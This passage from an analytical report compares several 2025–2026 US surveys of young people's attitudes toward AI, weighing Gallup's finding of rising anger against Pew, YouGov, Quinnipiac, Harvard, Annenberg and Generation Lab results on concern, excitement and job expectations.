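Each Gallup survey measures a group at one moment, so the two surveys show only one change in anger. Anything else that rose over the same year could explain that change equally well. The share of students with school rules on AI rose by 23 points and the share of workers who see more risk than benefit rose by 11, but that doesn't make school rules twice as important, because a small change can anger people more than a large one.

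Anger about AI could also lower the ratings people give it. Someone who becomes angry about AI because they lost a job may then rate it worse on everything, including whether it helps people learn. The falling ratings would then look like a cause of the anger even though they were partly a result of it.

Another difficulty is that many of the workers who changed their minds about risk may also have stopped believing that AI speeds up work. With the 40-point gap in anger assumed earlier, the shift in views of risk would add 4.4 points of anger, and the 10-point fall in the belief that AI speeds up work would add another 4. The total of 8.4 is almost the whole rise of 9, but it counts twice anyone who changed their mind about both.

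Gallup could use the individual answers it already has to check whether anger is more closely linked to worries about jobs or to doubts about learning. Comparing people who share one view but differ on the other would help separate the two. To learn whether a change in beliefs came before a change in feelings, researchers would need to survey the same people several times. Because schools adopted AI rules at different times, researchers could also compare how students' anger changed after a school introduced rules with how it changed over the same months at schools that hadn't yet done so.

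## What other surveys of young people found

Pew Research Center offers the closest independent check on Gallup because it has asked American adults nearly the same question about their feelings every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's latest round, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew varies the order of the first two answers to avoid favoring either one.

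McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group gave this answer. The table shows the share for each age group.

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +8 |
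| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −5 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 56% | 59% | +3 |

The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 25% in 2021 to 19% in 2024, 14% in 2025 and 11% in 2026.

The one-year rise of 8 points may or may not exceed sampling error. Pew's margin of error implies an effective sample of about 2,960 adults. If people under 30 made up a fifth of that sample in both years, the margin of error for a change in their answers would be about 6 points. If they made up a tenth, it would be about 8 points. The 16-point rise since 2024 is well above both margins.

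Pew ran its 2025 and 2026 surveys in June, so the period between them overlaps the year between Gallup's surveys by only about nine months. Some of the rise could have come in the spring of 2026, after Gallup had finished. The longer rise, from August 2024 to June 2026, covers the whole year between Gallup's surveys.

Two other differences matter less. In 2021 Pew's question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, a description later versions left out. But the figure for under-30s in 2022, with the current wording, was 29%, so the rewording doesn't explain the rise. Pew also surveys a fixed age range, so about one person in 12 is new to the group each year. The newcomers would have to feel very differently from the 29-year-olds they replace to move the result by more than a point or two.

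### Young adults caught up with older ones

In 2024, under-30s were the age group least concerned about AI, 8 points below the next group and 20 points below people aged 65 and over. By 2026, they were more concerned than the two middle groups and nearly as concerned as the oldest. Older Americans had mostly become more negative about AI between 2021 and 2023, so young people came later to a view that many older people already held.

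The 2025–2026 figures alone are weak evidence that the change was specific to young people. Concern rose by 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, and the 5-point gap between that change and the one among under-30s could easily be chance. The share who were more excited than concerned fell by 3 points in both groups. The changes since 2024 are much stronger evidence. Concern rose by 16 points among under-30s and by 4 among those aged 30 to 49, but fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64.

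In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Over the same year, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup also ran this survey, so it is a less independent check than Pew's. But its question about harm has no "agree" option and no list of emotions, so it avoids the main doubts about the wording of the Gen Z surveys.

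### How concern can rise while anxiety stays flat

Pew found more concern among young people, and Gallup found no clear change in anxiety. The two results are compatible because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup asks them to rate each feeling separately. A person who loses excitement can move to "more concerned than excited" on Pew's question without becoming any more concerned.

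Pew's own figures for under-30s show how far this could go. In every 100 of them in 2025, 47 were more concerned, 14 were more excited, and the other 39 felt both equally or didn't answer. Suppose that nobody's concern changed over the next year, but 11 people lost some excitement:

- 8 of them had felt both equally and are now more concerned than excited.
- 3 of them had been more excited and now feel both equally.

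The new totals are 55 more concerned, 11 more excited and 34 in between, which match Pew's 2026 results. A real increase in concern could have produced the same totals, and Pew's question can't distinguish between the two explanations.

"Concerned" is also a milder and broader word than "anxious". Someone can be concerned about what AI will do to elections or to other people's jobs without feeling anxious. A young person who is angry about AI can only express that in Pew's survey by choosing "more concerned".

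Pew's surveys do support Gallup's finding that the gap between negative feelings and excitement widened. Among under-30s, concern exceeded excitement by 33 points in 2025 and by 44 in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, anxiety exceeded excitement by 5 points in 2025 and by 20 in 2026.

### YouGov's list of feelings

The polling firm YouGov comes closer to Gallup's approach because it asks about many feelings at once. Respondents choose from a list of ten, selecting all that describe how they feel about advances in AI. YouGov also ran surveys at about the same times as Gallup, one from March 5 to 7, 2025, overlapping with Gallup's first, and another from March 31 to April 2, 2026, four weeks after Gallup's second and a week before Gallup published its results.

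The table compares YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026). The 2025 sample was 1,132 adult citizens, including 280 under 30, and the 2026 sample was 1,099, including 283 under 30.

| Feeling | Under 30, 2025 | Under 30, 2026 | Change in points | Change among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 43% | 30% | −13 | −4 |
| Skeptical | 43% | 40% | −3 | −6 |
| Impressed | 41% | 30% | −11 | −2 |
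| Cautious | 39% | 45% | +6 | 0 |
| Hopeful | 35% | 26% | −9 | −1 |
| Excited | 31% | 22% | −9 | −3 |
| Concerned | 29% | 39% | +10 | 0 |
| Overwhelmed | 20% | 18% | −2 | −3 |
| Scared | 15% | 20% | +5 | +1 |
| Indifferent | 13% | 11% | −2 | −1 |

"Angry" is not on the list, and nothing on it is a good substitute.

Because so few respondents were under 30, the margin of error for most of these changes is about 10 points. The drop in curiosity exceeds that margin and the drop in being impressed barely exceeds it, while the changes in excitement, hopefulness and concern are slightly too small. Each change is weak evidence by itself, but together they are more persuasive because all four clearly favorable feelings fell by at least 9 points among respondents under 30 and by 4 points or less among all adults.

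Excitement fell partly because under-30s selected fewer feelings overall, an average of 3.1 each in 2025 and 2.8 in 2026. If they had chosen every feeling 9% less often, excitement would have dropped from 31% to about 28%. That doesn't account for the other 6 points of the fall, or for the increase in under-30s choosing "concerned" and "cautious".

YouGov offered "curious" as an answer both times, and excitement and hopefulness still fell by 9 points each. So Gallup's new "curious" item is unlikely to be the only reason for the falls Gallup measured, although the YouGov sample is too small to rule out a sizable effect.

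A simpler question in the same polls gives clearer evidence. In 2025, 26% of under-30s expected AI's effects on society to be somewhat or very negative. A year later 44% did, a rise of 18 points, more than the margin of error of about 10 points. Among people aged 65 and over, the share fell 10 points, from 54% to 44%.

YouGov's respondents come from a panel that anyone can join. YouGov weights their answers on several characteristics, including past votes, but has less control than Pew or Gallup over who is on its panel. Such a panel can still track change reasonably well if the same sorts of people keep joining.

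### Why the percentages can't be set side by side

Quinnipiac University's pollsters call randomly generated telephone numbers and ask people how excited they are about AI, and then how concerned, with four answers to each question from "very" to "not at all". Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults polled between March 19 and 23, and gives separate results for Gen Z adults, born from 1997 to 2008. In that group, 35% were very or somewhat excited and 78% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 13% were both.

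So four pollsters measured young people's excitement about AI within about four months of one another, and their figures run from 11% to 35%.

| 2026 survey | What counted as excited | Excited | Closest negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, ages 18–29 | Choosing "more excited than concerned" | 11% | 55% more concerned than excited |
| Gallup, ages 14–29 | Agreeing that AI makes them excited | 22% | 42% anxious |
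| YouGov, ages 18–29 | Selecting "excited" from a list | 22% | 39% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, born 1997–2008 | Answering "very" or "somewhat" excited | 35% | 78% concerned |

Most of the difference between the surveys' results probably comes from their questions. "Somewhat excited" is an easy answer to give on the phone, and it accounts for 31 of Quinnipiac's 35 percentage points. Pew's category is much harder to qualify for, because a person who is very excited but equally concerned doesn't count.

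Gallup and YouGov both report 22%, but the match is a coincidence because they measured feelings differently. Gallup's respondents had to react to every emotion, while YouGov's could skip any word on the list. An unticked box might mean that the person doesn't feel that way, feels it only a little, or stopped reading after the first few words. There is also no fixed conversion between the two measures, since Gallup's figure is much higher than YouGov's for curiosity (49% against 30%) but lower for hopefulness (18% against 26%).

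It therefore makes sense to compare each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones. The trend figures in Quinnipiac University (2026) don't include excitement or concern in 2025, so they can't show how those feelings changed over the year. On a related question, 55% of adults of all ages expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The 2026 figure for Gen Z adults was also 55%.

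### Expectations about jobs

Survey results are most consistent on jobs. Pew asked in August 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share of under-30s who expected fewer rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 30 to 49 it rose from 66% to 74%, so here too the youngest group nearly caught up with the next one. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, whose question covers the next 10 years, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026. The share who expected more fell from 14% to 5%.

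In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 81% of Gen Z adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, compared with 70% of all adults. But only 26% of employed Gen Z members were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. People can expect a bad job market for everyone without thinking their own employer will soon replace them, and many people in their early twenties may not see their current job as the one they have to protect.

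The Harvard Institute of Politics's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 from November 3 to 7, 2025, in the second half of the year between Gallup's two surveys. Fifty-nine percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Forty-four percent expected AI to take opportunities away from them, while 14% expected it to create them. The poll confirms that worry about work was widespread before Gallup's second survey, but a single poll can't show whether that worry was growing.

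### Evidence that points the other way

On some survey questions, young people seem more hopeful about AI than older people. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was at least somewhat likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. A third of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group.

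This is compatible with the change over time that Gallup reported, because young people can become less hopeful and still be more hopeful than their parents. Most under-30s in the May poll also thought shared gains were unlikely, and 60% were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on.

It's also doubtful that young people are more optimistic. Stewart and Tanner cite a Pew survey from February 2026 in which only 14% of under-30s expected AI's effect on society to be positive, two points below the average for all ages. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel that was also randomly recruited. In the spring wave of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 9% of under-30s expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years, compared with 17% of all adults. Even in YouGov's own poll at the start of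 April, under-30s were no more likely than other adults to expect good effects on society (30% and 31%). The optimism in the May poll may depend on its wording, or on who joins an opt-in panel.

*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that young people's mood has soured. The polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for Axios from July 29 to August 4, 2026, and 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier or more so. The mood could still have soured, because up to 29% could have become less comfortable, which is enough to produce a 9-point rise in anger. The 71% also includes anyone who disliked AI in 2025 and dislikes it just as much now. The question relies on people remembering how they felt a year ago, and "comfortable" may partly mean knowing how to use the tools.

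Gen Z adults' trust in information from AI changed little between Quinnipiac's two polls. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 27% said they could hardly ever trust it, compared with 25% in 2026. The share who trusted it most or almost all of the time fell from 30% to 26%, a small change for a subgroup of a national poll. These results suggest that young adults' feelings about AI soured without much change in how far they trust its answers. In YouGov's results, however, the share of under-30s who trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information fell from 64% to 53%.

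Annenberg's surveys also suggest that the souring may have paused after Gallup's second survey. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in two waves, from February 17 to March 20 and from June 16 to July 19, 2026. The share of under-30s who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 53% to 47%. Each wave had only a little over 200 people in that age group, so the fall could be chance, but there is no sign of a further rise. Over the same months, though, the share of under-30s who opposed new data centers in their own area grew from 58% to 70%.

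### No second measure of anger

None of these surveys included a question about whether AI makes young people angry. Pew and Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement, YouGov left anger off its list, and Generation Lab asked about comfort. The spring round of Harvard IOP's poll, *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), reached 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 within a month of Gallup's second survey but had no questions about AI.

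The Harvard poll also asked young people to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. The published list includes topics that only 1% mentioned, such as housing and crime, but not AI, though a few mentions of AI could be among the 11% of answers grouped as "other". This hints that people who tell a pollster AI makes them angry may not think about it much otherwise.

Gallup surveyed Gen Z again in May and June 2026 for its annual study. The overview in Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026) covers school, relationships with adults and readiness for the future, but gives no new figure for anger about AI.

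The closest support for a rise in anger is a rise in strongly negative opinions. In YouGov's polls, the share of under-30s who expected AI's effects on society to be *very* negative rose from 10% to 23%, a 13-point increase that exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points. More anger could explain both this increase and the growing share who have no trust in how businesses use AI, but so could alarm, or young people simply having made up their minds.

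Pew's findings support the loss of excitement, and YouGov's do so less firmly, but only Gallup's two surveys show the rise in anger. Other pollsters can't check that rise now, because they can't ask a new sample how it felt in March 2025. Gallup could still test its 2026 figure by repeating the question. A third result near 31% would make it unlikely that the 2026 figure was a fluke, while one near 22% would suggest either that it was a fluke or that the anger had passed.
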